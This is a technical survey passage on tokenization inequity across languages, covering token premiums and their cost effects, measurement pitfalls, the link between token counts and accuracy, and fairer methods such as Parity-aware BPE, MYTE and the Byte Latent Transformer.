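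Model size probably matters as well. The experiments with clear gains used models with 8.5 million to one billion parameters. Larger models are trained on far more text, which gives them more chances to learn to rebuild split words, so they may benefit less from better cuts. But MorphBPE produced gains at both 300 million and one billion parameters, and none of these experiments trained matched models larger than that. The idea that the benefit fades with size is reasonable but untested.

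The type of task only partly explains when following morphemes helps. In Telugu, alignment had an independent effect only on structure prediction, but in Korean the largest gains were in sentence similarity and reading, which depend on meaning as well as grammar. The Korean tokenizer also restored base forms, which border F1 doesn't measure. A tokenizer could find every border in 즐거운 and 즐겁다 and still give their shared stem two unrelated tokens. Consistency, which Asgari and colleagues measured, may therefore be a better guide than alignment.

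The choice of baseline may matter most in practice. The Turkish and MorphBPE experiments compared their tokenizers only with BPE. In Telugu, plain Unigram beat every version of BPE, including the morphology-aware ones, and it needs no dictionary or annotated words. Switching from BPE to Unigram may therefore provide part of the reported gains. This simpler option matters more for Tigrinya than for Turkish, because the languages that would benefit most from better tokenizers usually have the fewest annotated words.

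Researchers could settle the question by training models of several sizes on one agglutinative language, separately with BPE, Unigram and a morpheme-based tokenizer. They would compare how well the models predict the same text per character, which removes the effect of token length. The text should include informal writing, where grammar programs make the most mistakes.

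## Why some languages need more tokens, and what it costs

The Turkish tokenizer that Bayram and colleagues built from a dictionary keeps word stems whole, but it uses about 50% more tokens than BPE. Even if a model reads the text well, a language that needs more tokens for the same content costs more to use, because companies usually charge for access by the token. Answers also take longer, because the model writes them one token at a time, and less text fits into a prompt, because the model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once.

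### The token premium

Researchers compare languages by counting tokens in parallel text, meaning the same sentences translated into each language. The token premium of a language L with a tokenizer T is

P(L, T) = (tokens T needs for the translations into L) / (tokens T needs for the English originals)

Both counts cover the whole collection, so long sentences affect the premium more than short ones. A premium of 1 means that the language needs as many tokens as English.

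Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, ran 1,997 English news sentences and their French translations through Tekken, the tokenizer of Mistral NeMo. The English text became 53,975 tokens and the French 70,724, or 1.31 times as many. At the same price per token, a French prompt therefore costs 31 percent more. French text also takes up more of the context window, which is the number of tokens a model can handle at once. A window of 128,000 tokens holds as much content in French as about 98,000 tokens (128,000 / 1.31) hold in English.

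Larger premiums change what people can afford. In *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) estimated the monthly bill for a hypothetical customer service bot that handles 100,000 chats on GPT-4o. An English chat uses 800 input tokens and 400 output tokens, so it costs 0.6 cents at $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The table converts their rupee figures to dollars and applies the same arithmetic to Santali, a language of eastern India with its own script.

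| Language | Premium, GPT-4o's tokenizer | Monthly bill | Content that fits in the same window |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | $600 | 100% |
| Hindi | 1.57 | $940 | 64% |
| Tamil | 1.98 | $1,190 | 51% |
| Odia | 5.01 | $3,000 | 20% |
| Santali | 13.72 | $8,230 | 7% |

The estimate assumes the bot reads and writes only in the customer's language. Real bots often start each chat with fixed instructions in English, which would narrow the gap. OpenAI's later GPT-5 uses the same tokenizer as GPT-4o, so the premiums also apply to it. The choice of model can affect the cost even more than the premium does. In English, the same bot costs 16 times as much on GPT-4o as on Sarvam 105B, from the Indian company Sarvam AI, though Arimbur and colleagues did not compare the quality of the answers.

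Long conversations can widen the gap, because many programs resend the whole conversation with each new message. Google charges $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro when the prompt has up to 200,000 tokens, and $4 above that. Serval simulated a conversation that grows by 5,000 tokens per turn in English and 1.41 times as many in French. The French prompt reaches the higher price at turn 29 and the English one at turn 41. Between those turns, each French message costs 2.8 times as much as its English counterpart, and the cumulative extra cost of French rises from 41 to 112 percent, then falls to 51 percent by turn 80. Some providers charge less for repeated text that is stored between turns, which would reduce these costs.

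Training a model also costs more in a language that needs more tokens. Twice as many tokens probably make training roughly twice as expensive, because developers normally cut training text into sequences of a fixed length, so the number of sequences doubles. Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, calculate that the cost quadruples, because attention compares every token in a sequence with every other, but that would apply if the sequences became twice as long.

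### Premiums in 2023 and 2026

Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues introduced the term in 2023 in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*. They found that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as others for the same text. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, published the same year by Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, examined the effect on prices in 22 languages. Speakers of the languages with the longest token sequences paid more and tended to get worse results.

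Both studies predate today's tokenizers, so Serval repeated the measurement in September 2026 on news translated into 124 languages and varieties. The table shows which tokenizers had the lowest and highest premiums for some of these languages.

| Language | Lowest premium | Highest premium |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | 0.95 (DeepSeek) | 1.40 (Tekken) |
| French | 1.31 (Tekken) | 1.58 (Llama 3) |
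| Basque | 1.54 (Tekken) | 1.89 (Qwen3) |
| Wolof | 1.62 (GPT-4o) | 1.79 (Qwen3) |
| Hindi | 1.34 (Gemma 3) | 4.56 (Qwen3) |
| Khmer | 2.43 (Gemma 3) | 14.32 (Tekken) |

The median language needed between 1.69 and 2.15 times as many tokens as English, depending on the tokenizer. Khmer, Lao, Tibetan and Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, needed 10 to 14 times as many on their worst tokenizers. French ranked between 9th and 24th for fewest tokens, despite the large amount of French text on the web. Chinese needed fewer tokens than French on six of the seven tokenizers tested, and the exception was Tekken, made by the French company Mistral. The tokenizer from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, is the only one in the table on which another language needs fewer tokens than English.

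The same language can need far more tokens with one tokenizer than with another. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, translated 120 short pieces of help for beginning Python programmers into five languages. Bengali needed 1.56 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer, but about 4.5 times as many with the tokenizers of two open models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral 7B. A school that runs one of these open models on its own computers to avoid paying per token would therefore have to process almost three times as many tokens for the same Bengali lesson as it would with GPT-4o.

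Newer tokenizers have helped some languages far more than others. Arimbur and colleagues measured 25 languages of India, counting Kashmiri twice because it has two scripts. From GPT-4's tokenizer to GPT-4o's, the premium fell from 4.78 to 1.57 for Hindi and from 12.48 to 5.01 for Odia, but rose from 12.76 to 13.72 for Santali. The tokenizer of Sarvam 105B, designed for Indian languages, had premiums between 1.21 and 2.50 for all of them, including 1.81 for Santali, which shows that Santali's high premium is avoidable.

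Many Indians type their languages in Latin letters. On GPT-4's tokenizer, this took only 25 to 53 percent as many tokens as the native script, so writing Hindi in Latin letters avoided many of the extra tokens it needs compared with English. On GPT-4o's tokenizer, the two scripts take about the same number of tokens in most of the languages tested, and on Sarvam's, Latin script usually takes more. Mizo, a language of northeastern India, takes 1.8 to 2.1 times as many tokens as English on every tokenizer that Arimbur and colleagues tested, even though people normally write it in Latin script.

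### Figures that mislead

Some premiums look low only because the tokenizer has discarded part of the text. A tokenizer without byte fallback may replace a stretch of text it can't represent with a single "unknown" token. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) counted tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. He found that Tucano, a Brazilian model with a vocabulary built for Portuguese, loses as much as half of the text in non-Latin scripts this way, and he left the affected cells of his table empty.

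The premium also depends on the translation. Two Brazilian Portuguese versions of the same declaration gave premiums of 1.22 and 1.15 with one tokenizer, so a difference of a few hundredths between two languages means little. Translations can also be longer than their originals. The French news sentences in Serval's test have 1.18 times as many characters as the English ones, and each character needs 1.11 to 1.33 times as many tokens, depending on the tokenizer. Tekken's premium is 1.18 × 1.11, or 1.31. More than half of the increase comes from the length of the French text, and splitting words differently would not remove that part.

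Mixing English into technical text can make a language's token premium look smaller. In the Python lessons, Roy and colleagues left error names such as TypeError in English, as Bengali teachers do. When they kept only the items written almost entirely in Bengali letters, the premium for the shortest phrases rose from 1.65 to 2.11.

Comparing languages by tokens per word is a more serious mistake. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) divides the tokens per word in an African language by the tokens per word in English and calls the result the premium. This equals the ratio of total tokens only if a text has the same number of words in both languages. Zulu is agglutinative, and one Zulu word often translates several English ones, so a Zulu translation has fewer words and the premium overstates how many extra tokens it needs. Yoruba words tend to be short and numerous, so the premium understates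 the extra tokens for Yoruba. The table compares Somide's figures with Câmara's counts of total tokens, both for GPT-4o's tokenizer.

| Language | Ratio of tokens per word (Somide) | Ratio of total tokens (Câmara) |
|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 2.26 | 1.62 |
| Kinyarwanda | 1.88 | 1.47 |
| Hausa | 1.35 | 2.15 |
| Yoruba | 1.85 | 3.14 |

The two columns come from different texts, so they should not match exactly, but the order of the languages is almost reversed. Somide estimates the yearly bill for a busy chatbot at $412,000 in Zulu and $339,000 in Yoruba, against $183,000 in English. Judged by total tokens, Yoruba would be more expensive than Zulu. For Amharic, the two definitions give similar figures, 7.4 and 6.8. An Amharic answer takes about seven times as long to generate as an English one at the same number of tokens per second. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*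 avoids tokens per word because linguists have no definition of a word that works for all languages. In Inuktitut, for example, a single word can mean "They wanted to catch a walrus".

The Yoruba figure of 3.14 may be too high. Computers can store an accented letter either as one character or as a plain letter followed by separate accent marks, and the second form can take far more tokens. Somide and Serval convert all text to the first form before counting, but Câmara does not mention doing so. His premium for Vietnamese, which is full of accents, is 4.07 with DeepSeek-V3's tokenizer and 1.47 with Qwen2.5's. In *TokLens*, Chiu (2026) found a much smaller gap between the same tokenizers on Vietnamese Wikipedia articles, 1.8 against 1.3, measured per character relative to English. The way the declaration stores its accents could explain the difference. Yoruba's many accents may inflate its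 figure in the same way, but its premium on the Python lessons, 2.37, is still well above 1.85.

Premiums can also mislead when used to compare tokenizers, because each one is measured against the tokenizer's own English token count. A developer could lower a premium, even below 1, by making the tokenizer use more tokens for English. Sarvam-1, an earlier tokenizer from Sarvam AI, has a premium of only 1.07 for Marathi, but it needs 17 percent more tokens for English than GPT-4o's tokenizer does. When Arimbur and colleagues divided its Marathi count by GPT-4o's English count instead, the result was 1.25.

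Prices per token can't be compared between companies for the same reason, so the useful comparison is the price of a whole document. Anthropic has not published the tokenizer for its current Claude models, but it offers a free service that counts tokens. Using it, Serval found a French premium of 1.45, in the middle of the range. But Claude's tokenizer cuts all text more finely. It turned the English news into 84,000 tokens, where the others produced 52,000 to 54,000, and the French into 122,000, compared with 71,000 for Tekken. If Anthropic and Mistral both charged $3 per million tokens (an invented price), reading the French news would cost 37 cents with Anthropic and 21 cents with Mistral.

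### Why equal data does not give equal counts

An obvious cause of high premiums is that developers give most languages a small share of the tokenizer's training text. Serval isolated this effect by training tokenizers with 50,000-entry vocabularies on 48 megabytes of French and English parliamentary text and changing only the French share. The French premium was about 1.82 with no French in the training text and 1.17 with 25 percent French. Raising the share to 75 percent reduced French tokens by only another 2.3 percent and increased English tokens by 3.8 percent. A modest share was therefore enough for French, which is close to English in script and vocabulary.

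Tokenizers with vocabularies of the same size can split the same word into very different numbers of tokens. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3 both have vocabularies of about 128,000 entries, but Llama's tokenizer cuts the Ukrainian word for "responsibility", *vidpovidalnist*, into four tokens and DeepSeek's cuts it into eight (Ovcharov, 2026, *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*). Ukrainian averaged 2.7 tokens per word across six tokenizers, compared with 2.3 for Polish and Czech, whose grammar is about as complex. Ovcharov attributes Ukrainian's higher average to a smaller amount of Ukrainian text.

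A language's share of the training text does not fully explain how many tokens it needs. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* tested this with about 7,000 tokenizers, each trained on a single language. The main comparison used 300 megabytes of text for each of 97 languages. The number of tokens needed for the same translated sentences still varied widely between languages, with both BPE and Unigram and at every vocabulary size.

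To find the cause, the researchers tested how well three features of a language or its data predicted the differences between token counts. The overlap between the training text and the test sentences accounted for 24 percent of the differences, the average length of the tokens used for 17 percent, and the proportion of spaces in the text for 16 percent. All three together accounted for 30 percent. Because such correlations can mislead, the researchers also changed each feature directly and got quite different results.

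| Change | Effect on the token counts |
|---|---|
| Train on text translated from or into English, for seven badly compressed languages | about 1 percent on average |
| Give every language a larger vocabulary | lower counts, but differences between languages about as wide |
| Give each language its own vocabulary size | differences much smaller |
| Let tokens span several words | lower counts and smaller differences |

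The overlap with the test sentences was the best predictor, but improving it had little effect. Vocabulary size mattered only when it varied between languages. For each language, the researchers fitted a curve relating vocabulary size to token count and used it to find the size at which the test sentences should come to 56,000 tokens. When they trained tokenizers with these sizes, the variance between languages fell to about 15 percent of what it was with equal vocabularies. This fits Lopez's counts of parliamentary text, because a language like Finnish, which has far more distinct words than English, needs more vocabulary entries to cover the same share of its text.

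Some differences remained after these changes. They were related to how long a text is in each language and how many bytes its characters take in UTF-8, neither of which a tokenizer's vocabulary can change. The researchers trained no language models, so the study explains token counts but not accuracy.

### A rule that separates vowels from consonants

The fixed rules that split text before any merging can do more damage than a shortage of data. Many tokenizers use them to divide text into unbroken runs of letters. But Unicode does not classify the vowel marks of Indian scripts, such as the one in Hindi रो (*ro*), as letters. A rule that accepts only letters therefore breaks words at these marks, and no merge can rejoin the pieces.

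*Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) compares two tokenizers on Nepali, which uses the same script as Hindi. They differ only in whether the first rule accepts marks as well as letters. The letters-only tokenizer used 4.78 tokens per Nepali word. The other used 1.58, but needed about 2 percent more tokens in English. The researchers then raised the Nepali share of the training text from 5 to 95 percent. Tokens per word changed by 1.7 percent under the letters-only rule and by 33.9 percent under the other. The letters-only rule was preventing the tokenizer from using the added Nepali text, so a developer who saw only that result might wrongly conclude that more Nepali text doesn't help.

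The letters-only rule appears in 63.3 percent of the most-downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Arimbur and colleagues found that Qwen2.5's tokenizer uses about one token per character in Hindi and Marathi, even though its vocabulary has 151,665 entries, and the rule may explain why. For the affected languages, removing the rule takes much less work than fixing a shortage of text, although a developer still has to build a new vocabulary and retrain the model with it.

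### Does accuracy fall as token counts rise?

The best-known evidence that token count affects accuracy comes from African languages. Lundin and colleagues gave eleven models multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages on five subjects, including mathematics, geography and law. The models scored 30 points lower on average than in English. For the ten models whose tokens could be counted, the researchers fitted a line relating scores to tokens per word, separately for each model and subject.

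All 50 lines sloped downwards. Twenty-four of the slopes were statistically significant on their own, and 12 remained so after a correction for running 50 tests. In those 12, each additional token per word went with a drop of 8 to 18.5 points. The relation was weak for questions on global facts, where no slope survived the correction. The abstract of *The Token Tax* (2026), as published in the proceedings of a March 2026 workshop, states that tokens per word "reliably predicts accuracy". The revised paper reports only an association and adds that languages with little text in the training data also tend to have more tokens per word, so the study can't separate the two effects. The 50 slopes are also not independent evidence, because they all come from the same 16 languages. If Yoruba or Amharic is hard for models for any reason, it will pull down most of the lines at once.

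Lundin and colleagues' data include a comparison they do not emphasise, between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. The two models have the same tokenizer, so they receive the same tokens for each question. R1, a reasoning model, averaged 67.1 percent in the African languages and V3 averaged 54.0, but in English they were less than two points apart. None of R1's five slopes was statistically significant. High token counts therefore did not set a fixed limit on what the model could answer, though R1 may have spent part of its reasoning making up for poor tokens.

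Chiu tried to control statistically for the influence of training data. The study, from the student workshop of the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, covers seven open models and eleven languages on a hard multiple-choice test. Besides tokens per word, it measures the share of words that the tokenizer keeps whole. The amount of training text in each language is not public, so Chiu substituted the number of Wikipedia articles in the language and the share of the model's vocabulary in the language's script. The table shows how many points the score changes when a measure rises by one standard deviation, a typical difference between languages.

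| Allowing for | Tokens per word | Share of whole words |
|---|---|---|
| Model and its size | −1.3 (not significant) | +5.7 |
| Also Wikipedia articles | not significant | +4.3 |
| Also share of the vocabulary | −1.9 | +5.2 |

The link with tokens per word appears or disappears depending on the substitute for the training text, so the study gives little support to the idea that long sequences lower accuracy by themselves. The link with the share of whole words remains under every control. But that share is strongly correlated with the number of Wikipedia articles (a rank correlation of 0.77), and neither substitute captures the real training text, so some of its apparent effect may still come from the data. Tokens per word is also a poor measure for Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which don't put spaces between words. When Chiu left out those three languages, the result for whole words stayed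 about as strong.

Chiu also compared five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, which share one tokenizer and one mixture of training data. A tenfold increase in size added 34.9 points in English, where the tokenizer keeps 64 percent of words whole, but only 25.8 points in Hindi, where it keeps 4 percent whole. Chiu calls this a controlled experiment, but it controls the tokenizer only across model sizes. The languages differ both in how well the tokenizer covers them and in how much text Alibaba gave the model, so comparisons within the family cannot separate the two effects.

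Other results suggest that the link may be weak or depend on the task. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, found correlations of −0.34 and −0.17 between tokens per word and accuracy for two models, neither distinguishable from zero. The model with the stronger correlation scored 79 percent in Chinese, which had among the most tokens per word, and 68 percent in Spanish, which had among the fewest. But with only twelve languages, the benchmark could easily miss a moderate effect.

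### What a causal test needs

These studies all have trouble separating the effect of high token counts from the effect of scarce training text. A language with little training text gets a poor vocabulary, which raises its token count, and the model also learns the language badly, which lowers its accuracy. High token counts and low accuracy would occur together even if long sequences did no harm. Statistical controls help only as far as researchers know how much text in each language a model was trained on, and for most models they don't.

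To isolate the effect of tokenization, an experiment has to change the tokens while keeping the language, the training text and the model design the same. *When Multilingual Evaluation Assumptions Fail* (2026) comes close. It replaced BPE in Hindi, Nepali, Urdu and Arabic with a method that splits text along the units of each script, without adding data or enlarging the model. BPE scored up to 27 points lower in Nepali, while English was largely unaffected. The amount of data can't explain this gap, but the new method changed both where the text is cut and how many tokens result, so the harm could come from broken characters rather than longer token sequences.

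Two experiments described earlier separate length from other causes a little better. The number of tokens did not explain Unigram's lead over BPE in Telugu, and in Jang and colleagues' study, shorter encodings helped in Chinese and Korean but not clearly in Tamil and Georgian. The effect of length therefore seems to vary by language. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* cites careful experiments that found no relation between the number of tokens and performance in English, where tokenizers already compress text well.

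A fuller test would train models on one language with plenty of text, such as Turkish, using several tokenizers that split the same text into different numbers of tokens. It would repeat this with a tenth and a hundredth of the text, to imitate a language with less. If scarce data is the problem, scores should fall with less text under every tokenizer and differ little between tokenizers. If high token counts do harm of their own, models whose tokenizers need more tokens should score lower even when trained on all the text.

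Differences in setup could easily distort the comparison. A model that splits Turkish into twice as many tokens does twice as much computation on the same text, which may help it. But if its window holds a fixed number of tokens, it sees half as much Turkish at a time, which may hurt it. The windows should therefore cover the same number of characters, and the researchers should report results both for equal text and for equal computation. They would also need several training runs per tokenizer to rule out luck. Such projects are feasible at a small scale. Chiu points to TokSuite, for which researchers trained 14 language models identical except for the tokenizer. Varying the amount of text would connect such a project to the question about African languages.

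## Fairer vocabularies and byte-level models

High token counts raise costs, whether or not they lower accuracy, and several research groups have designed methods to make the counts more equal across languages. Some methods change how BPE chooses its merges. Others change the bytes that the model reads or use no fixed vocabulary.

### One merge of Parity-aware BPE

Ordinary BPE merges the pair that is most frequent in the whole training mixture, which favours languages with a lot of text. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025) changes only how the pair is chosen. The method needs training text labelled by language, and it uses a small set of parallel sentences to measure how well it has compressed each language so far. Suppose it is working on three languages and has reached this point (all numbers are invented).

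| Language | Tokens per parallel sentence | Most frequent pair in its text | Occurrences of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40 | in+g | 9,000 |
| Turkish | 55 | l+er | 1,300 |
| Amharic | 120 | E1+89 | 700 |

Ordinary BPE would merge in+g. Parity-aware BPE compares the token counts, finds that Amharic is the worst compressed, and counts pairs in the Amharic text alone. The most frequent pair is E1+89, the first two bytes of many Ethiopic characters, including both characters of ቤት "house". The program adds this pair to the vocabulary, applies the merge to every language's text, and compares the token counts again.

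If the merge shortens the average Amharic sentence to 110 tokens, Amharic still needs the most tokens and also gets the next merge. Turkish gets a merge only once Amharic needs fewer than 55. If that merge is l+er, it also shortens English words such as "ruler". This sharing saves more tokens than joining vocabularies learned separately for each language. The result is an ordinary merge list, so existing software can run it.

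A language can get stuck in last place, for example when most of its words are already single tokens and further merges hardly shorten its text. One variant therefore skips any language that has received more than twice its equal share of the last 100 merges. A hybrid variant uses ordinary BPE for the first half of the merges and the new rule for the rest. Developers without parallel text can instead set a compression target for each language, but this variant did the least to equalize token counts.

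### The Gini coefficient

Foroutan and colleagues measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. Arrange the n languages by their average number of tokens per parallel sentence, from the lowest, c₁, to the highest, cₙ. Then

G = (1/n) · (n + 1 − 2 · (n·c₁ + (n−1)·c₂ + … + 1·cₙ) / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ))

In the example, the weighted sum is 3×40 + 2×55 + 1×120 = 350 and the plain sum is 215, so G = (4 − 700/215) / 3, or about 0.25. After the merge reduces Amharic's count to 110, G falls to 0.23. Equal counts give 0, and values near 1 mean extreme inequality. Doubling every count would not change G, because it does not depend on the overall length of the sequences.

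The size of the improvement depended on the training text and the number of languages. These are the results for vocabularies of 128,000 entries. FineWeb2 and mC4 are two collections of web text.

| Training text | Languages | Gini, ordinary BPE | Gini, Parity-aware BPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb2 | 30 | 0.064 | 0.007 |
| mC4 | 30 | 0.067 | 0.027 |
| mC4 | 60 | 0.144 | 0.083 |

The headline result, an 89 percent cut in inequality, comes from the first row. The average sentence there took about 36 tokens with either tokenizer. With 60 languages, the cut was 42 percent and the average sentence grew from about 45 tokens to 47. The method needs little parallel text. With 100 sentences instead of 997, the coefficient in the first row was 0.014. However, the sentences used to guide the merges came from the same collection as those used to measure the result, so token counts may be less equal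 on other kinds of text.

To check for side effects, Foroutan and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters and tested them in 22 languages on up to 12 benchmarks. Average accuracy was higher with the hybrid tokenizer than with ordinary BPE in 14 languages, lower in 6 and the same in 2, and nearly all the differences were within the margin of error. Many scores were close to chance. In Turkish, the model with ordinary BPE scored 39.0 percent and the one with the hybrid scored 38.5, compared with 35 for guessing. The models were at chance or barely above it in Tamil and Bengali, so the tests in those languages could hardly have detected harm or benefit.

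Foroutan and colleagues also did not train a model with the tokenizer that reached a Gini coefficient of 0.007. The two hybrid tokenizers in the test were less fair by this measure, at 0.027 and 0.031.

### Why raw bytes are not equal

A model that reads bytes directly needs a vocabulary of only 256 entries, so no language can be underrepresented in it. Sequence lengths still differ between languages, because UTF-8 uses more bytes per character for some scripts than for others. In *MYTE*, Limisiewicz, Blevins and colleagues (2024) counted an average of 131 bytes per sentence in English and 305 in languages with non-Latin scripts and little training text. In the worst case, sentences were 3.5 times as long as in English. BPE inherits part of this inequality because it starts from the same bytes.

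UTF-16 and similar encodings change how many bytes a character takes. MYTE, short for morphology-driven byte encoding, assigns codes to morphemes rather than characters, assuming that translations of a sentence contain similar numbers of morphemes. Limisiewicz and colleagues ran Morfessor on word lists from 99 languages and kept 4,096 morphemes for each language, regardless of how much text it had.

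The codes need byte values that ordinary text does not use. MYTE frees 26 of them by writing each capital letter as a marker plus the lowercase letter. One value becomes the marker, and 24 others can begin a morpheme code. The first byte indicates the code's length and which of eight script groups it belongs to. In each group, the 64 morphemes that Morfessor ranked most useful get two-byte codes, the next 4,096 get three bytes, and the rest get four.

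The Telugu verb *ādhārapaḍatāmu* ("we depend") has ten characters, which take 30 bytes in UTF-8. If MYTE's list contains the verb's stem and two endings, with codes of three or four bytes each, the word takes 9 to 12 bytes. MYTE leaves the model with 256 possible input symbols, whereas MorphBPE keeps merges inside morphemes but still builds a large vocabulary.

| Languages | UTF-8 bytes per sentence | Relative to English | MYTE bytes per sentence | Relative to English |
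|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 131 | 1.00 | 109 | 1.00 |
| Latin script, little text | 147 | 1.12 | 128 | 1.18 |
| Other scripts, little text | 305 | 2.33 | 145 | 1.33 |
| Santali | 365 | 2.80 | 365 | 3.35 |

MYTE shortened the text of all 99 languages, by 1 percent in Vietnamese and Chinese and by almost 70 percent in Burmese. Among these languages, the highest ratio of text length to English fell from 3.5 to 1.7. Santali was not one of the 99, and none of them uses its script, so its text stayed the same length while English became shorter, which increased Santali's disadvantage.

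Limisiewicz and colleagues trained versions of ByT5, Google's byte-level model, on both encodings, with up to 1.23 billion parameters. The MYTE version predicted text better in every language they analysed, with the largest gains in scripts whose text MYTE shortened most. On tasks in languages with little training text, it scored higher at answering questions (75.3 against 73.2) but lower at turning requests into structured commands (19.6 against 25.1), and the two versions were about level at translation and finding names.

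### Patches instead of tokens

The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) also reads bytes, but it groups them into patches, and the large, expensive part of the model runs once per patch. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, place the borders with a separate small model that predicts the next byte. From its predictions they compute the entropy,

H(xᵢ) = −Σ p(v | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) · log₂ p(v | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁),

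where the sum runs over all 256 byte values v. Two equally likely next bytes give 1 bit, and 256 equally likely ones give 8. A new patch starts wherever the entropy exceeds a threshold.

In "George R.R. Martin", the G and the e after it are hard to predict, but the rest of the first name is nearly certain. The G therefore forms its own patch, and the e begins a longer one. A small encoder turns the bytes of each patch into one vector, a large network processes these vectors, and a small decoder writes the next bytes. The patch borders depend on context, and the model can still use the individual bytes.

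Pagnoni and colleagues used equal amounts of computation to train an 8-billion-parameter BLT and a model of the same size that used Llama 3's tokenizer. BLT scored higher on four of seven tests in English and code. The table gives translation scores in BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Language | Into English, Llama 3 tokenizer | Into English, BLT | From English, Llama 3 tokenizer | From English, BLT |
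|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 4.7 | 12.7 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Georgian | 1.7 | 7.4 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Amharic | 1.3 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Thai | 17.9 | 18.1 | 10.5 | 7.7 |
| Vietnamese | 31.2 | 31.0 | 28.4 | 23.7 |
| Average of 27 languages | 12.1 | 14.0 | 5.9 | 6.4 |

BLT gained most in languages such as Bengali and Georgian, whose words Llama 3's tokenizer cuts into many pieces. Its scores in those languages are still too low for usable translation, and it was clearly worse at writing Thai and Vietnamese. Pagnoni and colleagues did not measure how many patches each language needs.

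### Four methods on eleven languages

Each of these methods had beaten a baseline in its own study, but nobody had compared them under the same conditions. In June 2026, *Equity with Efficiency* (Lee, Qorib and colleagues) did so for English and ten languages used in Southeast Asia, including Chinese and Tamil. (This is a different Lee from those who led the two Korean studies.) The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each method on the same 100 million sentences, about 90 percent of them English. Both kinds of BPE had vocabularies of about 90,000 entries.

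| | Ordinary BPE | Parity-aware BPE | MYTE | BLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.220 | 0.028 | 0.086 | 0.212 |
| Average token premium | 1.73 | 1.24 | 1.23 | 2.87 |
| Training time, hours | 68 | 87 | 300 | 160 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (guessing: 33.3%) | 40.6 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 36.3 |
| Choosing a cause or effect (guessing: 50%) | 61.0 | 58.7 | 54.9 | 53.3 |
| Choosing the end of a story (guessing: 50%) | 57.2 | 56.7 | 50.6 | 56.5 |
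| Translation from English (BLEU) | 13.4 | 11.4 | 14.8 | 10.8 |
| Translation into English (BLEU) | 12.8 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 11.7 |

Parity-aware BPE gave the most equal token counts. Its average premium was 1.26 for languages in Latin script, compared with 1.30 for ordinary BPE, and 1.22 for scripts such as Thai, Khmer and Tamil, compared with 2.18. Ordinary BPE needed the least compute for training. Parity-aware BPE split the training text into 14 percent more tokens. That text was mostly English, so the counts must have become more equal partly because English, which had been the shortest, took more tokens.

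MYTE makes text lengths more equal across languages, but its sequences are much longer than those of ordinary BPE. It produced 269 billion bytes from text that BPE turned into 72 billion tokens, and training took more than four times as long. If providers charged the same price per byte as per token, users would pay about equally high prices in every language.

MYTE had a statistically significant lead on the first of the three semantic reasoning tests, but ordinary BPE did best on the other two, and MYTE was no better than guessing on the stories. The results therefore support Lee and colleagues' conclusion that MYTE is best at semantic reasoning only for the first test. MYTE did better in translation, where it led in both directions. The significance tests account for chance in the choice of test questions but not for random variation in training. The conclusions were the same when the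 models trained on equal numbers of tokens instead of equal amounts of text.

BLT did worst on most measures, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the small model that places the patch borders. That model's training text reflected the natural mix of the web, with 604,793 English sentences out of a million, 1,349 in Burmese and 236 in Lao. With so little Lao to learn from, it can predict hardly any Lao bytes, so the entropy is high almost everywhere and the text breaks into many short patches. BLT therefore reproduces the imbalance of its training text even though it has no vocabulary. Its average premium was 2.36 in Latin script and 3.38 in the Southeast Asian and Tamil scripts.

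This explains the unequal patches better than it explains the low scores. Training scale may also have contributed to the scores. Pagnoni and colleagues found that BLT versions with long patches trailed BPE when they had little training and overtook it only with more, and Lee and colleagues trained on far less text. Lee and colleagues did not retrain the border model on more balanced text, which would test their explanation directly.

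### Giving an existing model a new tokenizer

Fairer tokenization methods are easiest to adopt before training starts. A trained model has a vector for every token in its vocabulary and has learned to combine those tokens, so changing the vocabulary also requires changing the model.

BrahmicTokenizer-131K, which Shravan released in May 2026, adapts an existing vocabulary to Indian scripts. It reduces GPT-4o's vocabulary from 200,019 entries to 131,072, in part by deleting 38,345 tokens in nine scripts, including Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Cyrillic. Shravan then ran the remaining vocabulary on a billion tokens of mostly Indian text and replaced the 2,372 entries that were rarely or never used with pieces of Indian scripts. Odia received the largest share.

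| Tokens per word | GPT-4o's tokenizer | Tekken | BrahmicTokenizer-131K |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.22 | 1.27 | 1.24 |
| Hindi | 1.64 | 1.94 | 1.64 |
| Tamil | 3.15 | 3.59 | 3.12 |
| Odia | 6.79 | 18.18 | 4.13 |
| Average of 11 Indian languages | 3.10 | 4.87 | 2.84 |

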